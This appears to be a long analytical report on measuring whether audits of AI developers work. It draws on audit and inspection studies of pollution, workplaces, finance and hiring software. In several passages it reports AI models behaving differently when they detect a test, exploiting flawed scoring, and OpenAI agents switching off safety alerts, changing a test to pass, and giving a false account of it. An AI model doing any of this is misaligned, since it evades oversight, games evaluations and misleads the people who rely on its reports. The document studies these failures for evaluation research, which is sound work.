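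A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. It scored above 0.7 in all six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that they behave differently as a result. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

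A model may often recognise that it is being tested and still behave the same way when it isn't. However, OpenAI researchers write in a separate post that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. The newer studies measure the change in behaviour, but their results conflict on its direction.

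### Better or worse under test

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real cases, taken from anonymised records of the company's programming tool Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the results. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. If ignoring a warning counts as a violation, g was negative, and an auditor who relied on the test would have overestimated how often the models committed violations in use.

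A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because a model that takes a warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. But the guesses weren't randomly assigned, so harder cases could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure to respect the warning. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

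*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting illegitimate shortcut less often when told it was being tested. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added sentence said that the task was part of a test of its behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). Because only the sentence changed, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of tests with real use. However, the experiment covers a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. In an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws.

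Researchers with access to a model's internals can intervene more directly. An Anthropic system card, quoted by a commenter in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes an experiment that suppressed one of a model's internal signals that it was being tested. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing random signals had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result. Outside evaluators would need unusually deep access to repeat the experiment.

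*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness, explains why a model might behave better or worse during a test than outside it. The model may behave well because somebody is testing it, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences. An auditor therefore can't correct a test result by assuming that the real violation rate must be higher.

Researchers also disagree about how serious the problem is. In NPR's report, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for any very long-term goal. Both could be right, because a model with no long-term plan can still score differently in a test if it has guessed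 what the test rewards, which is enough to bias an estimate of V.

### What the remedies cost

Random timing stops a developer from preparing for a particular date, but people can still react once the auditor has arrived, as the hospital study showed. Zou considered a random schedule for air monitors and saw practical problems, since staff have to collect filters by hand and a schedule drawn up in advance might leak. An AI auditor arriving unannounced would need permission, equipment and staff ready all year, which is easier for an embedded evaluator than for a firm that signs a new contract before each release.

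A cheaper method is to choose past dates at random and ask for the records. If nobody knew about the audit on those dates, the company's behaviour then can't have been a reaction to it. METR and Redwood Research used a similar cut-off in their pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system during the pilot, so they assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, the day the exercise began, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. However, old records contain no information about a new model, and their quality depends on the company's logging at the time.

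Records from ordinary use also show how models behave outside tests, and the Codex comparison relied on them. Developers have to protect users' privacy, and someone still has to find the violations in the records, so the estimate again depends on the detection rate s. Ordinary use may also include few of the dangerous situations that most interest auditors. If a model has never had the chance to disable a safeguard in real work, its records will show no such violation, even if it would have disabled one given the chance.

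Tests that resemble real work can create those situations on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how Anthropic has started to build scenarios from real internal transcripts. OpenAI wrote tests based on its own incidents and found that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in use. That is encouraging, but OpenAI is reporting on its own work. Later models may also detect that a test is artificial when earlier models did not. Evaluators then have to rebuild their tests, after which new violation rates are no longer comparable with old ones.

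Imperfect tests could still support a comparison between audited and unaudited developers. If g₁ is the gap for the audited group and g₀ the gap for the other, and both take the same test,

measured effect = true effect − (g₁ − g₀)

so equal gaps cancel out. OpenAI found some support for using tests this way, since the models that scored better in its test tended to do better in real use too. But the gaps in that study differed by up to 27 points between models. Two models that respected warnings equally often in real use could have scored 27 points apart, which is larger than many effects an audit might plausibly have.

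Measuring continuously removes the distinction between watched and unwatched days. Zou found no gap at sites that measured pollution daily, and a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant, at sites that measured it one day in three. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. Continuous measurement also depends on somebody keeping the monitor running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where clusters of monitors showed signs of strategic shutdowns.

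An AI monitor can stop sending alerts without anyone intending it. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that switched off safety alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it interpreted the alerts as messages. An outside auditor should therefore check when the monitor was off and whether those hours differ from the rest.

### When observation never ends

Better conduct under observation should not be called a bias if the improvement is real and the observation is permanent. The improvement can be real, as it was for the patients who survived because of an inspection week. Under permanent observation, w equals 1 in the formula, so the term (1 − w)g disappears and the watched rate is the rate that matters.

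Some AI models are already observed almost all the time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. But the company runs these monitors itself, and they track the models' behaviour, not whether managers skipped an evaluation or released a model too early. w is still far below 1 for the company's own conduct and for observation by outsiders.

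Behaviour during a short period of observation may also differ from behaviour during a long one. Jena, who co-wrote the hospital study, compared an inspection to "an enormous fire drill". Staff who can stay extra vigilant for a week may not manage it for a year, and the study has no data on this because no hospital had inspectors all year. Zou suggests that more frequent monitoring would improve air quality, but the absence of a gap at sites monitored daily doesn't prove it, because pollution would also be equal on every day if daily monitoring had led everyone to stop making brief cuts.

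Even a model that is constantly monitored in real work may behave better or worse in a simulated test, so an auditor would need to take V from the monitored work rather than from the test.

A study of permanent observation should measure conduct after many months, when the novelty has worn off. For a temporary arrangement, such as Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI, researchers would also need records from after the team leaves. If violations then return to their old level, an estimate for the whole year should count the audit's benefit for only those four months.

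## What have studies of audits and inspections in other industries found?

The effect of oversight is easier to measure in industries that have hundreds of similar sites and an outcome researchers can check without the company's help. The closest parallel to AI safety audits comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Reformed audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator certifies auditors and can decertify those who file false reports, but the factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Before the experiment, factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480)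 for an audit, although a full set of measurements cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they never took.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 factories in two industrial regions that fell under the audit rules. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The reform had four parts:

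- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

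Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at a sample of factories in the ordinary system. They didn't tell the auditors there that this might happen, and they kept the results from the regulator. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of factories in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, ordinary audits falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%.

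Recorded violations rose under the reform even though true violations probably fell. The figures below combine the study's estimates for all pollutants, on the assumption that the back-checks were correct and auditors raised no false alarms.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit in back-checks (V) | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit in audit reports (r) | 16% | 33% |
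| Share of violations that auditors reported (s = r/V) | 35% | 86% |

Recorded violations rose 2.1-fold and detection about 2.5-fold. An official who saw only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had made factories dirtier. The fall in true violations, from 44% to 39%, is uncertain, partly because the researchers didn't choose the ordinary factories for back-checks entirely at random.

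Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have cut pollution for the day, as American polluters did on monitored days. This could explain some of the gap between audits and back-checks, but it wouldn't easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, or why auditors charged less than the measurements cost.

About six months after the last audit visit, survey teams measured pollution at 408 factories across both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.40). A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. One common measure of water pollution is the amount of oxygen the waste uses up. Its standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the limit was 30, so a factory at the average could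 cut this pollution by more than a fifth and still be at nearly five times the limit.

This helps explain why compliance hardly changed. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of 8. The reform mostly reduced the highest readings, which were also the most likely to bring a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A study that counted every breach of an AI safety framework equally could miss a similar improvement in the worst conduct.

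The average fall in pollution also depends on a few very dirty factories in the ordinary group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance. They believe the extreme readings are genuine, because those factories had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

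Both groups had auditors, so the experiment estimates the effect of a stricter audit compared with a weaker one. It doesn't show whether ordinary audits were better than no audits. It also can't separate the effects of the reform's four parts, because there were too few factories to test each one alone. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. However, the researchers introduced the bonus for every auditor in the reformed system at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

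There was also some evidence that auditors who had recently been back-checked at one ordinary factory reported more accurately at others, presumably because they realised that somebody might check those too. If this spillover was real, the experiment slightly understates how much the reform improved reporting.

In each year of the experiment, 26% to 36% of the factories in each group filed no audit report. When Duflo and colleagues looked only at the factories that filed, the fall in pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They suspect that especially dirty factories in the ordinary system avoided filing. A study of AI developers that included only those with published audits could be biased in the same way.

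The state government adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the benefits could shrink if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### Extra inspections in the same state

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, using the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the experiment doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The other plants still received their usual inspections, so the experiment measured the effect of adding inspections to an existing program, not the effect of inspection itself.

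The researchers think the extra visits did little because they were assigned at random. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it expects to be dirtiest. Half of all plants receive less than one inspection a year, while the worst may receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, for whom the regulator mostly reserves its harshest penalties. A plant slightly over the limit may only get a letter. The audit reform, by contrast, gave the regulator more accurate readings from all plants, including the dirtiest.

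To test this explanation, they built a mathematical model of how the regulator chooses plants. In the model's simulations, inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This ratio depends on the model, because the experiment did not directly compare random visits with extra visits of the regulator's choice. The regulator also had poor information, so even its choices were far from ideal.

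Random inspections measure the violation rate better than targeted ones, even if targeted ones prevent more violations. Suppose 10% of a developer's deployments are high-risk and half of those involve a violation, compared with 5% of the rest. The true rate is 9.5%. An inspector who found every violation in the deployments examined would record a rate of 50% if they examined only high-risk deployments, but 9.5% on average if they chose deployments at random.

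### Workplace inspections in the United States

Studies of workplace safety come closer to comparing inspection with no inspection. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected.

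Researchers studying workplace inspections had to find a measure of injuries that an inspection would not distort. Employers keep injury logs, but inspectors often find gaps in them and order employers to fill them, so recorded injuries can rise when real ones don't. Levine testified to Congress that after the federal workplace safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturers reported more than doubled.

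The researchers instead counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who are hurt at work. Some injured workers never claim, but an inspection does not change the incentives to record claims. If the same share of injuries leads to a claim in both groups, claims and injuries fall by the same percentage.

The study found that injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection and their cost fell by 26%, with evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. It found no detectable harm to employment, sales or company survival.

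The study was not a true randomised experiment. In a review, the US Department of Labor notes that the researchers didn't know which employers had been in the pool for random selection, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and size. Some employers in that group might have been selected and then skipped, because inspectors had some discretion. The department rates the causal evidence as "moderate". In the study's favour, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

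The same researchers later studied a genuine lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to choose among workplaces with very high injury rates. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that workplaces the lottery chose had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

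The estimate is low partly because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces over those four years, and inspected 24% of the others within three years of the lottery. Dividing the 3% by the difference between the two inspection rates gives a rough effect of 5% per inspection. In the published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report a larger effect of 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The longer period and a different method of adjusting for late inspections may explain some of the difference. They also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most, which fits the finding on targeting in Gujarat.

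Older studies disagreed on whether inspections had any effect. Levine lists three, published between 1979 and 1991, that found no link between inspections and injuries. None used random selection. Inspectors often visit after an accident, which makes inspected workplaces look more dangerous. But injury rates tend to fall back after a sudden rise, which can make an inspection look effective even if it did nothing. Because these errors bias the results in opposite directions, finding no link doesn't show that inspections failed.

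The California study and the federal lottery study both estimate the effect of being inspected where the law already allows inspections. The comparison employers also knew that an inspector might come, and Levine acknowledges that the California study could not measure the effect of that threat.

He also warned in his testimony that a voluntary scheme can look effective because of which companies join. Companies in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industry average, but only companies with below-average rates can join. If 100 average companies adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck. Only those could become members, so the members' records would show an improvement after adopting the methods. AI audits would appear to work for the same reason if only developers with few recent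 incidents agreed to be audited.

### Inspecting the auditors

In financial auditing, a public body can inspect the auditors themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. It is also responsible for foreign audit firms whose clients sell shares in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in.

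Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used those refusals to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation.

The warnings and reported weaknesses are both recorded problems, so on their own they could mean that these auditors had worse clients. The accounts make that less likely, because worse clients would probably have manipulated their figures more. But governments decided which auditors the PCAOB could inspect, and countries that refused may have had different laws or business practices from those that agreed. The study estimates how audit quality changes when an official body can check the auditor, not the effect of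 having an audit. Researchers can sometimes learn from refusals of access in this way if they can still see outcomes both where access was allowed and where it was refused. They could here because foreign companies with American listings publish accounts.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators, and Anthropic is paying one of them. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, has proposed letting developers keep this choice but requiring the auditor to hold a government licence. The government would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations to certify developers against them. Developers that opted in would gain some protection from legal liability, and a verifier that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose its licence. Supporters hope that competition would push verifiers to get better at measuring AI safety,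 and that independence would keep the facts separate from political decisions.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl replies that verifiers would compete by being quick, cheap and undemanding. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies already had government certification, but it did little to restrain them because any penalty would come about a decade later and would never threaten their survival, whereas refusing top ratings would have lost them business immediately. Scholl acknowledges that Arthur Andersen's clients left it after Enron, but says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

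The proposed licence would deter verifiers from being lenient only if officials could catch leniency often enough. Suppose leniency earns a verifier an extra $5 million a year and losing its licence would cost it $50 million. Leniency is then profitable on average unless the verifier has at least a 10% chance of losing its licence each year. That chance could be far lower if bad certificates are discovered only after a disaster.

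The evidence from Gujarat supports much of Scholl's case. Ordinary auditors there already held a form of licence. They had to meet technical standards, renew their certification every two years and stop auditing a factory after three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reports. They still misreported 29% of readings as compliant. Research on credit ratings gives similar evidence. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

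But the experiment also shows that private auditors can do honest work under different rules. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both the ordinary and the reformed systems, and they reported more pollution at factories in the reformed one. The difference therefore didn't arise only because the reform attracted better auditors.

Scholl considers random assignment as a remedy but objects that it would remove the competition meant to drive innovation. The Gujarat study partly addresses this objection, because auditors there could not compete for clients but could still earn more by being accurate. However, the researchers paid auditors to use a standard procedure accurately. They did not test whether auditors would invent better ways to measure pollution, which matters here because AI evaluators still have to develop many of their methods.

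The evidence on changing payment alone is weaker. The reform changed the payer, the fee, the method of choosing auditors and the checks on their work together, so nobody knows how much a central fund would help if developers still chose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay without checks would have helped much, since auditors could have kept the money and changed nothing. The improvement at ordinary factories after a back-check tentatively suggests that checking can help even when the client pays. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more in Gujarat's ordinary market, which suggests that some clients would pay for accuracy.

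A verifier licence would therefore be more convincing with independent back-checks, and even more so if developers could not choose the verifier. Without either safeguard, it would resemble the system that failed in Gujarat.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for an AI study is to measure the outcome separately from the audit, in both the treatment and control groups. The Gujarat study did this with back-checks, and the California study did it with compensation claims.

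The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to AI audits. Factories in Gujarat responded to honest reports because a regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI developer might change its behavior less if it faced only a modest fine, or more if it feared losing a major release.

There are also far fewer developers than factories. The estimate of the fall in pollution came from about 200 factories, because the researchers left out those that were also in the inspection experiment. Its standard error was about 0.1 standard deviations. If 12 AI developers varied as much as those factories, a similar comparison would have a standard error of

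0.099 × √(200/12) ≈ 0.40

The 95% interval would extend about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, nearly four times the effect found in Gujarat. Even the federal lottery, with more than 13,000 workplaces, left some doubt about whether inspections reduced injuries.

Random assignment of auditors would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment, and a team could audit a factory in three one-day visits. An AI auditor may need months to learn how a developer works, and few organisations have the skills to do the audit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor has to invest heavily in understanding a client. Longer assignments would save effort, but they would also give the auditor and developer more time to grow close.

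Finally, pollution is easy to measure twice. Someone rechecking an audit in Gujarat could return to the same chimney ten days later, use the same equipment and compare the two readings. A second reviewer could similarly check whether an AI developer skipped an evaluation by looking for a record of the test. Checking whether the evidence justified releasing a model is much harder, because two careful reviewers might disagree even if neither was lenient.

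## What has been measured so far about audits of AI developers?

There is far less evidence about audits of AI developers than about inspections of factories and workplaces. Some of the evidence on AI developers comes from public products, which outsiders can test before and after an audit without the company's permission.

### Face-analysis software before and after a public audit

In 2018, the Gender Shades audit tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs. The products made more mistakes with women and with darker-skinned people, and the auditors named the companies when they published the results. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the August 2018 versions of the products.

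*Actionable Auditing* reports that all three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their overall error rates on the test photographs fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points.

This design avoids the problem of undetected violations because the researchers knew the right answer for every photograph and could count every error in both rounds. They still needed to know what would have happened without the audit, since companies update their software anyway. For comparison, they tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66% and Kairos's was 6.60%. For darker-skinned women, the rates were 31.37% and 22.50%.

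The weakness is that nobody tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in the first round. A difference-in-differences estimate needs the change in error rates for both the named companies and the comparison group, but the study has only the later figures for Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's overall error rate had been about 17% at the time of the first audit, it would have fallen as much as the most improved named company's did, and there would be no sign that naming companies had helped.

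Although the figures are missing, error rates for darker-skinned women probably fell by at most 18.6 points for Amazon's product and 27.5 points for Kairos's. Larger falls would mean that the products had once done worse than guessing between two answers, which is wrong half the time. The falls among the named companies ranged from 17.7 to 30.4 points, so at least one of them probably improved by more than Amazon or Kairos did.

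Even that difference might not be an effect of the audit, because a company that starts with very poor results has more room to improve. The comparison could also understate the audit's effect if Amazon and Kairos read the published results and improved their products in response. A company could also have tuned its software to this kind of photograph without making it much better at recognising other faces.

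The same approach is harder to use with language models. A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which a face classifier doesn't do. Safety tests of chatbots also often require someone to judge whether an answer was dangerous, whereas face-analysis errors are easy to score.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish it. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require such audits of commercial products. The audits check only whether a tool's results differ by race and gender.

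Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

That figure is weak evidence of how many employers broke the law. An employer that posted nothing may have ignored its duty, or it may not have used a tool that the law covers. Some employers had stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The law changed those employers' behavior, but a count of posted audits does not distinguish them from employers that ignored it.

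A second count comes much closer to measuring detection. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's own review had found one.

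This was in effect a back-check, so it gives an estimate of the city's detection rate. If all 17 instances were real and included the one the city had found,

s = 1/17 ≈ 6%

The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 27%. If the city's finding was separate from the 17, the estimate is 1/18, which also rounds to 6%.

Some of the 17 potential violations may have been false alarms, but the city's detection rate would reach 50% only if 15 of them were. The Comptroller's staff may also have missed violations, which would make the true detection rate even lower. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which reprints the Comptroller's summary, reports that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Anyone rechecking the same employers from outside would face a similar difficulty.

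The city's results suggested that about 3% of these companies had a problem. The recheck suggests up to 53%, depending on how many companies accounted for the 17 instances. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and its compliance reviews inaccurate.

The city has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Any later rise in recorded violations may therefore reflect better detection rather than worse conduct by employers.

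These counts don't measure whether the audits made hiring fairer. To find out, a researcher would have to measure how the tools treated applicants before and after the law, and compare the results with those for similar tools that employers used elsewhere. The detection estimate is still useful for thinking about AI developers because a missing hiring audit is a bit like a skipped safety evaluation. In both cases, an inspector has to notice that something isn't there.

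### Two outside researchers inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test how well the company monitored its internal AI agents. The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October.

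METR found several new weaknesses that could have let OpenAI's agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. For agents that OpenAI ran internally on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, METR estimated that the monitoring system was set up to check only about 75% to 94% of the traffic (the eligible traffic), according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

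That estimate limits how high OpenAI's detection rate could have been. Suppose the monitors caught 80% of misbehaviour in eligible traffic and none in the rest. If misbehaviour was equally common in both, the overall detection rate would be between 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% and 0.94 × 0.8 = 75%. It would be lower if agents misbehaved more often in unmonitored traffic. The published findings describe the monitors' coverage and weaknesses but not the share of real violations they caught, so the 80% is invented.

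OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches when they published. Retesting even a few would have been useful. If they had retested ten patches, chosen at random from a long list, and all ten had worked, they could have been 95% confident that at least 74% of the patches on the list worked.

This pilot offers some of the better evidence so far that outside reviewers caused a repair. The weaknesses were new, the researchers reported them, and OpenAI then said it had fixed them. CNA also quotes the company as saying the findings helped strengthen its safeguards. But OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring system, so its own staff might have found some of the weaknesses a few weeks later. The pilot had no comparison group to measure how much the reviewers sped up the repairs.

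A repaired weakness also doesn't prove that violations became less common. On 3 and 6 October, weeks after the researchers had left, OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). In the first case, an agent turned off alerts. In the second, an agent moving code left out its monitoring functions and changed a test to check that they were absent. When someone later asked about the monitoring, the agent gave an answer that OpenAI calls false. The repairs may have worked and the agents used other routes, or OpenAI may not have finished the repairs by then.

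### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are acceptably low, so METR could in principle compare Anthropic's reasoning before and after a review.

The best-documented change concerns a survey of Anthropic's staff, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating its own research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough. Given only the evidence in the original report, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model was incapable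 of some important kinds of research.

METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the second, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence. The cause of the correction is fairly clear, because a company would be unlikely to correct that particular answer at that time unless somebody had pointed it out. But the correction improved a document and didn't necessarily change how Anthropic developed its models.

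METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. METR's comments may have prompted the revision, but the existence of two versions doesn't prove that they did.

In a third change, Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It did so after discovering that its filters against help with biological weapons were off in 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A researcher could easily credit the change to METR's review instead, because METR had questioned a "very low" rating in the February report, but that review covered automated research, not the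 filters. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap in filtering increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

METR's level of access has varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments. The reviewers started before Anthropic announced its arrangement for embedded evaluators, and did not have that level of access.

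In November, METR published the results of a deeper assessment and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised new safety measures and a report on how well Anthropic is meeting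 its own safety policy.

If Anthropic adopts those measures, METR's assessment may be part of the reason. But Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of development while METR was still working, and the company was also bringing in embedded evaluators. A before-and-after comparison could not separate these influences. Anthropic also invited METR, so its response to criticism may not represent how a less willing developer would respond.

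### What developers changed in their safety frameworks

Outsiders can observe some of a developer's conduct without any special access, because safety frameworks are public. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks to see whether developers tell readers when they change their commitments.

Zhu collected the frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, how binding it was, or what had to happen after a bad test result. Zhu checked each change against the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

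Eight of the pairs came with an account, and these pairs contained 392 material changes. Under a strict standard, the account had to identify the commitment or class of commitments that had changed and the direction of the change, and 252 changes (64%) did not meet it. Under a lenient standard, the account only had to mention the commitment or its general class, and 118 changes (30%) still did not meet it. The difference comes from vague descriptions. For instance, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but a threshold that had given doubling the rate of research progress as an example no longer included any number.

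Zhu found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, or moved it to another document, but that figure leaves out entirely new commitments. Across the 12 pairs, developers weakened, removed or moved 230 commitments, and strengthened or added about 250. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakened commitments went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

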